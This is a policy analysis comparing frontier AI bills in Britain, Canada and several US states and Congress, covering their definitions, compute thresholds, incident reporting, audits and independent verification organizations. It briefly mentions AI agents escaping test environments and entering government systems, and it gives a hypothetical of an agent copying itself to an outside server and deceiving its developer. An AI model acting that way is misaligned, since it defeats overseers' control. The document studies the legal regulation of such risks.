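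The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, concentrated on frontier AI. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in British safety rules. For example, officials have no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or submit to independent checks of their safety claims. The committee recommended targeted legislation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, measures against misuse, and an international convention.

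The two private members' bills have little in common with the committee's list, though Holmes's included outside audits and Sobel's would control training. The American bills are much closer. By July 2026, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification and emergency powers had all appeared in them. The committee may have borrowed from those bills or heard the same ideas from researchers and companies. It credits neither British bill in its summary, and it proposes making the misuse of models a crime, whereas Sobel's bill would criminalize developing some of them.

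Parliamentary opinion shifted between 2024 and 2026. In May 2024, the month Holmes's first bill fell, the Commons science committee concluded that Britain was right to rely on existing regulators, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. By late 2026 two other committees wanted new powers. The business committee attributed part of the urgency to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems. Those incidents explain the change better than a bill that peers had passed unamended two years earlier.

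On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles for international rules on AI: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and keeping AI in the hands of people who will use it well. Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's report (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles and the report do overlap, particularly on incident reports and outside experts, and the committee had published only 12 days earlier. But Byrne had an interest in claiming credit, and Burnham attributed his intervention to a letter from the AI Security Institute and to talks with AI companies and other leaders.

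The business committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, so neither private member's bill has yet influenced one. The debates will matter to British law only if ministers eventually write such a statute. If it created an AI Authority with the powers Holmes proposed, or included Sobel's list of precursor skills, that would be much stronger evidence that the bills had shaped it than a general transparency requirement would be.

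### Canada's bill and the voluntary code

Canadian ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) five months before the release of ChatGPT. The bill would have covered "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations. Companies would have had to assess and reduce risks, monitor their systems and notify the minister if a system was likely to cause serious harm. Critics objected that the government had consulted too little and was asking Parliament to approve a law whose scope nobody knew.

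In September 2023, while a Commons committee was studying the bill, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The model developer Cohere and the telecommunications company Telus were among the first to sign. Signatories promised, among other things, to assess risks, test their systems for weaknesses and work on ways to label AI-generated content.

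AIDA's influence on this code is easier to establish than either British bill's influence on policy. In the code, which came after the bill, the government describes the measures as steps to take before binding regulation under the act. The code's six headings also match a distinctive list of principles in a companion document to AIDA that the government published in March 2023: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness.

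The other conditions are harder to meet. Each principle has precedents in earlier international guidelines, and some of the code's measures resemble promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The United States obtained those promises without a comparable bill before Congress, so Canada might have obtained some sort of code without AIDA. AIDA's clearest effect was on how the code was organized and on its status as a temporary measure ahead of regulation.

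Companies signed the code while AIDA was still expected to pass, so their signing reflects the influence of a pending bill, not a failed one. A company may agree to light commitments because stricter rules seem likely or because it hopes to shape them, and both reasons weaken when the bill fails. Private members' bills rarely create this pressure.

The code may also have influenced the bill. In November 2023, Champagne sent the committee amendments that would have added specific duties for general-purpose AI systems, which the original text had not mentioned. The committee never reached them because it was still working on the privacy part of the larger bill when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

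The prorogation removed the legislation but left the code in place. Companies could still follow the code, but with no act coming into force, no regulator or court could require them to. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the technology's economic benefits.

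## Definitions compared from bill to bill

Drafters of American frontier AI bills have copied so much from one another that the bills' definitions fall into two families. One includes SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The other began with SB 53 and includes the rewritten RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. All seven texts use the 10^26 threshold, which predates them all.

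The table lists the texts roughly in the order legislators settled their wording. The Illinois row uses the engrossed bill, the version the state Senate sent to the House.

| Text | Covered model | Covered developer | Harm threshold | Reportable incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for over $10 million | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes one | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | Unrequested autonomous behavior, stolen or escaped weights, failed controls or unauthorized use, if the risk of critical harm rises |
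| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same four kinds, plus critical harm itself |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Anyone who trains one; "large" above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that raises the risk |
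| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million; "large" above $500 million | Close to SB 53, without the single-incident limit | No actual harm needed; deception not included |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Anyone who trains one; "large" above $50 million in revenue with $1 billion in AI spending over three years; "very large" above $5 billion with $10 billion | Same figures as SB 53 | Like SB 53, but weight theft and loss of control count without injury |

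### The 10^26 threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

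SB 1047 uses the same figure, in the same units, as the executive order. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted when the bill passed that it drew on concepts from the order, and the definition of a computing cluster leaves little doubt that it did. Both texts describe machines "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Wiener's bill left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, though, and none of the later texts restored it. That threshold would have partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small, specialized models.

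President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all still use its phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, also says that SB 315's threshold mirrors the order's.

The order is therefore a common source, so the number alone is not evidence that SB 1047 influenced anyone. Later drafters may still have taken the number from the vetoed bill, since many of them probably saw it in a state bill rather than in a revoked order.

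The compute threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations, but it now covers more models. In June 2024, committee staff knew of no model that SB 1047 would cover. By 2026 a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Drafters who expected this growth had to decide who could change the threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower it from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). An Under Secretary who found dangerous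 models below the threshold would have to ask Congress to lower it.

### From training cost to revenue

An early version of SB 1047, summarized in a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that people could reasonably expect to be comparable. The second test might have covered a developer that matched the leading models with less computing power. By June 2024 legislators had replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million at average cloud prices, which narrowed the bill. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the Legislature could change this amount, in arguing that the bill's requirements were not onerous.

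SB 1047's enrolled text also covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The June version set no minimum cost for this, but the enrolled text set one of $10 million, presumably to spare small companies and researchers who adapt open models. None of the later texts has a separate threshold for fine-tuning. SB 53 instead adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to the original model's total.

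New York's legislators kept the $100 million training cost but replaced the fine-tuning rule with one on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Distillation can get around a compute threshold because the smaller model needs far less training. An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, covered a distilled model only if its computing cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article that the legislature had passed and replaced it with a new one. Neither the new text nor the FRONTIER Act mentions distillation.

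The RAISE Act's new article replaces the old spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains. *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as identical in scope except for a few qualifiers in the New York law. One of these exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

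A revenue test is attractive because a company with $500 million in sales can afford a compliance department, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products may train a more capable model than a company with millions of customers. Obernolte and Trahan addressed this in the FRONTIER Act by counting what a company spends on AI development as well as what it earns. SB 1047 also included a spending test, but it applied to a single training run. The two bills share no wording on the point, so there is no particular reason to think one led to the other.

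### One developer under seven texts

Alder, a hypothetical company, has trained one model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. Its revenue was $40 million last year and $70 million over the past three years, during which it spent $1.2 billion on AI development. It has no affiliates and offers its model in California, New York and Illinois.

| Text | Alder's position |
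|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered in full |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Covered in full as a large developer |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | A frontier developer with lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside the frontier rules, if the $50 million test uses last year's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A large frontier developer, but not a very large one |

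Alder's model is the same in every row, but Alder would have had the full set of duties under both texts in the SB 1047 family and is not subject to most of them under the three enacted laws.

The results also depend on prices. At Alder's prices, 10^26 operations cost $75 million, so a model would need about 1.33 × 10^26 operations before its training cost reached $100 million. If computing became half as expensive, Alder's training run would cost $75 million, and neither SB 1047 nor the June RAISE Act would cover it. The minimum for coverage would then be about 2.67 × 10^26 operations. As chips improved, developers could therefore have trained ever larger models without coming under either text, unless legislators had lowered the dollar figure. SB 53 doesn't have this problem, but under it Alder would become a large developer if its revenue rose above $500 million, even if it never trained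 another model.

Now suppose a second company, Birch, takes a copy of Alder's model and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations for $30 million. SB 1047 would have made Birch a developer with the same duties as Alder. The June RAISE Act would not have covered Birch, which has spent far less than $100 million on computing. Under SB 53, Birch's version is a frontier model, because the law counts all 2.4 × 10^26 operations behind it. But Birch probably isn't a frontier developer. The codified definition, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Alder used most of it. Illinois's SB 315 omits those words, so Birch would have a harder time arguing that it isn't a frontier developer there.

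### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", so its casualty threshold can't be compared with SB 53's, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The damage threshold doubled, from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53. New York's amendments lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries in the June text to more than 50, and left the damage threshold at about $1 billion. The lower casualty threshold broadened New York's definition, although the amendments weakened most of the law.

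SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." SB 53 instead uses the term "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to such an outcome. Defining the risk rather than the outcome suits a law that mostly requires companies to describe how they assess and manage risks.

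SB 53 also changed the kinds of harm covered. It dropped SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity and added a category for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 covered a model that gave people "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure, but SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the damage falls outside SB 53's definition. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover some of these cases again, because it adds a "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model might help someone develop, though its definitions section doesn't define the term.

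SB 1047 also counted the combined damage from a series of cyberattacks. SB 53 counts only deaths and losses from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not reach its threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act draft left out the single-incident limit. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan put it back in the FRONTIER Act.

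The exclusions are some of the better evidence that part of SB 1047 reached the law. Both California texts share a fairly peculiar pair of exceptions, one for harm from information that is already public and one for harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the public-information exception among the changes legislators made in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. This part of the vetoed bill was a concession to industry, and it returned only when legislators needed one to advance the new bill.

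SB 53's version of that exception is also a little stricter. SB 1047 would have let a developer point to any public source other than a covered model, including a smaller chatbot, while SB 53 rules out foundation models of any size as sources. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity and falls in share value, and both exclusions reappear in New York's amended law and the FRONTIER Act.

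Some of SB 53's wording is closer to the June text of New York's RAISE Act than to SB 1047. SB 1047 referred to conduct with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An earlier print of the RAISE Act had "limited human intervention", which legislators changed to "no meaningful human intervention" before they passed the bill. SB 53 has "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which matches the RAISE Act's "no meaningful" and SB 1047's longer list. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also share the $1 billion figure and a phrase about a model evading the control of its developer or user. Some contact between the drafters seems likely, but it is unclear which bill influenced the other, because legislators were amending both in 2025 and an advocacy group could have supplied the same language to both.

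### Which incidents count

The clearest copying from SB 1047 is in the RAISE Act's definition of a safety incident. Both texts begin with a model behaving autonomously "other than at the request of a user", then list "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use. The items come in the same order and in almost the same words. Biden's order has no such list. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, observed in *RAISE Act* that some of the act's provisions mirrored the vetoed bill.

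Nothing on the list is in New York law today. The amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces it with SB 53's four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's test environment and copies itself to an outside server, but nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047, this would have been an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the texts that copy it, this is an incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

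The FRONTIER Act omits the words about death and injury from its items on model weights and loss of control, so the same escape would count. The federal drafters may have returned to the broader categories that SB 53 had before September 2025, or they may have noticed what the enacted wording left out. Their June draft already did not require actual harm, though it had no item on deception.

### Shared wording that proves little

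SB 1047 defined artificial intelligence in one sentence, as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose autonomy can vary and which can work out from its input what outputs to produce. SB 53 uses the same sentence, word for word, to define an AI model. This match doesn't establish that SB 53's drafters copied SB 1047, because by 2025 they could have taken the sentence from several other sources. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had revised its definition along very similar lines in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act is close to the OECD's wording. SB 1047's early version was even closer to the EU's. In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom signed AB 2885, which put the finished sentence into several California laws.

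Grouping the bills by their definition of AI would also misidentify which ones are related. The June RAISE Act has SB 1047's incident list but a different definition of AI, which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The FRONTIER Act follows SB 53 in most respects but refers to that same federal definition. SB 315, whose other definitions are almost identical to SB 53's, uses the definition of AI in an Illinois law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Drafters often define a basic term like AI to fit other laws in their own jurisdiction, so the definition is a poor guide to where the rest of a bill came from.

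A list of crimes is much more informative. SB 53 covers a model whose conduct, in a human, would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense". The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 have exactly the same list, and the FRONTIER Act's is almost the same. New York's penal law generally calls theft larceny and treats extortion as one way of committing it, so someone drafting from scratch in Albany would be very unlikely to write the list this way. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act both described the crimes by mental state, as those that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". New York's drafters evidently worked from California's text both times, first from the vetoed SB 1047 and then from SB 53, which was already law.

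### Copies in Illinois

Illinois is the best place to see which version drafters elsewhere choose, because its legislators wrote at least three frontier AI bills, each combining older text in a different way.

SB 315, which became law, copies the statutes enacted in California and New York. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe it as modeled after those laws. The senators' statement suggests copying rather than coordination between the three states, though it doesn't rule out help from an advocacy group. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come almost entirely from California's SB 53. New York had by then adopted California's definitions, so a drafter who consulted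 both laws would have found much the same text in each.

A second bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), would have added rules on chatbots and children to a frontier AI law. It uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and $500 million revenue test. It also includes a sentence from the June RAISE Act about what happens when a developer sells all its rights in a model, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act both contained that ban, but it is in neither California's nor New York's enacted law. The Illinois drafters restated it using SB 53's term "catastrophic risk" in place of "critical harm".

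The same Illinois bill adapts a sentence from SB 1047's opening findings. The 2024 California version described AI's potential benefits for Californians, including "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science", and its power to "push the bounds of human creativity and capacity". The Illinois version replaces Californians with Illinoisans and wildfires with agriculture. The sentence probably came by way of SB 53. It has no legal effect, so its reuse shows how wording passes from bill to bill but not whether anyone found the vetoed bill persuasive.

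The third bill uses the older vocabulary for a different purpose, to limit developers' liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, after Hochul had agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act but before the rewrite became law. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), uses the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", and its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage matches New York's June text. A developer that published a protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

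That purpose may explain a small change in the definition of a frontier model. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. SB 3444 uses "or", so a model needs to meet only one of these tests. Developers don't welcome a broad definition when it imposes duties on them, but this one would have protected them from lawsuits.

A developer with a similar protocol could also have gained protection under Illinois's SB 3444, which set its compute test at 10^26 operations, by committing to the safety and security rules that the EU made under Article 56 of its AI Act. Those rules apply to models presumed to pose systemic risk, and that presumption starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

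## Duties compared from bill to bill

SB 53 kept two of SB 1047's nine main provisions, weakened two and dropped five. Legislators elsewhere have since taken up several of the dropped provisions, and one, the yearly outside audit, is now law in Illinois.

| SB 1047 provision | Fate in SB 53 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol | Kept, as the frontier AI framework | Copied in New York and Illinois |
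| Public computing cluster | Kept | Proposed in Illinois, then dropped |
| Incident reports | Weakened: 15 days instead of 72 hours, and fewer kinds of incident | 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | Weakened: covers only employees who work on safety risks | Illinois copied SB 53's version |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped | Senators discussed a federal duty of care in 2026 |
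| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | Law in Illinois; also in the federal drafts |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Federal bills would let officials order a stop |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Dropped | In Alex Sobel's British bill |
| New state agency | Dropped | New York gave an existing department power to make rules |

### What California kept and weakened

SB 1047's enrolled text would have required a developer to write its safety and security protocol before it began training a model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Its protections also had to meet the duty of reasonable care. SB 53 sets no such standard. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it "simply requires developers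 to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but a weak framework can still satisfy the law.

I count this duty as kept because SB 53 retains much of SB 1047's procedure. Both bills require the company to publish the document with redactions, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. But SB 1047 also required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and required the company to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 includes neither duty. It instead forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

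CalCompute was easy to keep because neither bill funded it, and both made it depend on money that the legislature might provide later. In February 2026, the Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, a close copy of SB 53 that renamed the cluster "ILCompute". The copying was hasty, and one clause in the bill still mentioned incident reports to "the State of California". Illinois legislators corrected that clause in SB 315, the bill that became law, and left out ILCompute.

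SB 315 also has a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 3312, which had copied California's 15 days. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. SB 1047 used the same words, which are better evidence of borrowing than the number of hours. The number could also have come from the EU's data protection law, but that law counts its 72 hours from when a company becomes aware of a breach. The wording may have reached Illinois through New York, which also has a 72-hour deadline.

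SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers who were contractors, unpaid advisers or corporate officers, as well as employees. They could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even one too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 still requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. SB 1047 would have required the same of all covered developers.

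The two bills' fines differ less than their maximum amounts suggest. SB 1047's fines of 10% or 30% of training costs would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to write a missing protocol, but probably could not have had the company fined for the omission alone. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for a missing document or a late report, even if nobody is hurt.

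Removing duties won over few senators. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the final Senate vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8, almost the same as on SB 1047. Support grew more in the Assembly, from 48–16 on SB 1047 to 59–7 on SB 53. Newsom's decision mattered most, though, because the legislature had already passed the stricter bill.

### What California dropped

SB 1047's shutdown duty would have covered training and every copy of a model the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it responds to serious incidents, but lets the developer decide whether that response includes shutdown. The emergency orders in the federal bills of 2026 are useful only if developers can carry them out, and SB 1047 would have made developers prepare for that.

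SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they meant to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. SB 53 and SB 315 contain nothing comparable. Sobel's bill does, but its drafters could have found the idea in many places. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and in January 2024, just before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

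California has twice rejected a dedicated AI safety body. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which SB 53 left out. In 2026, SB 813 proposed a commission to set standards for assessing AI systems, but legislators removed it shortly before the final vote.

### Audits

The audit duty has changed more than any other. Its versions differ in what the auditor must decide, as well as in dates and fines.

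| Text | Who audits | What they check | How often | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | An auditor accredited by a new state division | Compliance, certified before release | Certificate required from 2028 | 10% of development costs, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 1047 as passed | A third party following state rules | Compliance with the developer's safety duties, including reasonable care | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of computing costs, then 30%, on the same condition |
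| SB 53 before September 2025 | A third party | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Yearly from 2030 | Up to $10 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | A third party with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | A federally licensed independent verification organization | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Twice a year | Up to $1 million a day |

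Of these texts, only the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless maintained in their analysis that the bill was not a state licensing regime. By August, legislators had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that would have started two years sooner.

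An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care, which is close to deciding whether its model was safe enough. An auditor under SB 315 has the easier job of checking whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework promises two tests for biological weapons risk, and the company runs both and publishes a summary, it passes that part of the audit even if both tests are poor. The Great American AI Act draft would also have the auditor assess whether the framework was adequate.

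Illinois does not license auditors, but the Illinois General Assembly's final text requires them to have experience working with experts on frontier model safety and forbids developers to make payment depend on the results. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If it skips the audit, the state can fine it up to $1 million without showing any harm, according to the General Assembly's engrossed version. In that respect, the Illinois audit is more enforceable than the one SB 1047 would have created.

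The audit clause in SB 315 closely resembles the one in SB 1047. Both require the auditor to assess how the company polices itself, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and require the lead auditor to sign the report. The Illinois text refers to personnel responsible for "such implementation", but nothing earlier in that item mentions implementation, so the phrase looks like a leftover from another draft. The clause almost certainly descends from SB 1047 but may have come through another bill, such as an early version of SB 53.

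Within Illinois, the audit requirement in SB 315 probably came from HB 4705, by Representative Daniel Didech. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of HB 4705 lists third-party audits of large frontier developers, which Edly-Allen's copy of California's SB 53 lacked. Didech and Edly-Allen then sponsored SB 315 together, combining the text she had copied from California with an audit. Illinois therefore enacted part of a duty that California's legislature had removed, along with the provisions that California had kept.

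OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it, according to the Daily Herald. The House passed it unanimously. In California, by contrast, legislators removed audit requirements from at least four AI bills, including SB 53, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis traces such requirements through several bills, including ones on chatbots and on bias in health care. As of July 2026, California had not made audits of AI systems compulsory in any field.

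The committee's staff thought the main obstacle to an audit requirement was that nobody had settled who could perform audits or by what standards. They took this from a letter in which trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The complaint is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Illinois passed its audit requirement without first creating such a profession. By 2026, leading developers also accepted audits, and the Illinois version left them in charge of the framework that auditors would check.

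The Illinois audit will probably affect companies in California too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since large developers offer their models everywhere. A company is unlikely to keep a separate framework for Illinois, so an auditor there will in practice examine much the same document that California's SB 53 requires. A developer can follow a federal regime instead of Illinois's SB 315, but only if that regime requires equivalent or stricter audits.

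Independent auditors may be hard to find. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into a security incident involving OpenAI. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. METR may have needed the credits to do the work properly, but accepting such gifts makes an auditor dependent on the company it examines. It is unclear whether free credits would count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois law.

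### SB 813 without its liability shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to protect AI developers from lawsuits through certification. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications whose developers exercised "heightened care". If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would have been a defense in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

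Suppose a certified medical system recommends the wrong dose and harms a patient. Normally, the patient could win by proving that the developer had been careless. Under SB 813, the developer could have defeated that claim by showing that the certificate was valid on the day of the injury.

Fathom, the policy group that sponsored the bill, had a stake in the result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) reports that Fathom considered itself one of only a handful of organizations qualified to become certifiers. Committee staff warned that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. They also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence and that the attorney general could not modify the certifiers' plans. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree about liability,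 both opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 10–0.

Legislators then weakened the shield. The fiscal estimate in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a "rebuttable presumption", which an injured person could have overcome with enough evidence. The Appropriations Committee still held the bill on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026. A state commission would now designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). These would still certify AI systems, but certification would no longer give developers a defense in court. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7. TechNet, a trade group, objected that it lacked "clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since companies had much less reason to volunteer for an assessment without the legal defense.

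Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for every industry. In August, legislators removed the commission and gave its remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Assembly approved the result by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August. The Senate agreed the same day, by 37–0 in LegiScan's action history and 39–0 in its list of roll calls. SB 813 had failed in committee in 2025, but Newsom signed it on 9 September, before the two-year session ended.

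The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. IVOs may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. The liability shield has been reduced to a clause saying that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 similarly treated the quality of a company's safety protocol as "relevant but not conclusive" evidence of reasonable care, but such wording is too common in American law to suggest that SB 813 borrowed it.

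The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* credits the governor's expert panel with recommending independent evaluation. The panel published its final report in June 2025, after SB 813 had stalled. Its advice may help explain why the signed bill passed, but is less convincing as the source of the original plan.

Newsom signed a second audit bill at the same time, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). It was presumably AB 1405, which McNerney had presented as SB 813's companion. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* would require AI auditors to enroll with the state before carrying out any audit that state law requires. California's frontier AI law requires no audits, so the state is building a system for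 approving auditors that frontier developers don't have to use. Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited but has no such system.

### How IVOs reached Congress

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 used the term "independent verification organization" for its federally licensed auditors. The Assembly committee's staff called this "a concept shared with SB 813". The name was in McNerney's bill five months before the federal draft appeared, and it is distinctive enough that a connection is likely. But the staff did not say who borrowed from whom, or that Fathom took part in the federal drafting.

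A Virginia bill makes Fathom, or another group promoting the same plan, a plausible common source. LegiList's *HB 797* describes licenses for IVOs that assess AI systems against "best practices for the prevention of personal injury and property damage". The same phrase appeared in SB 813 in 2025, before its certifiers were renamed. Virginia legislators introduced HB 797 on 13 January 2026, eight days after McNerney's amendments brought the name IVO into SB 813. The Virginia drafters could have adapted the California text in that time, but it seems more likely that someone offered similar language in both states.

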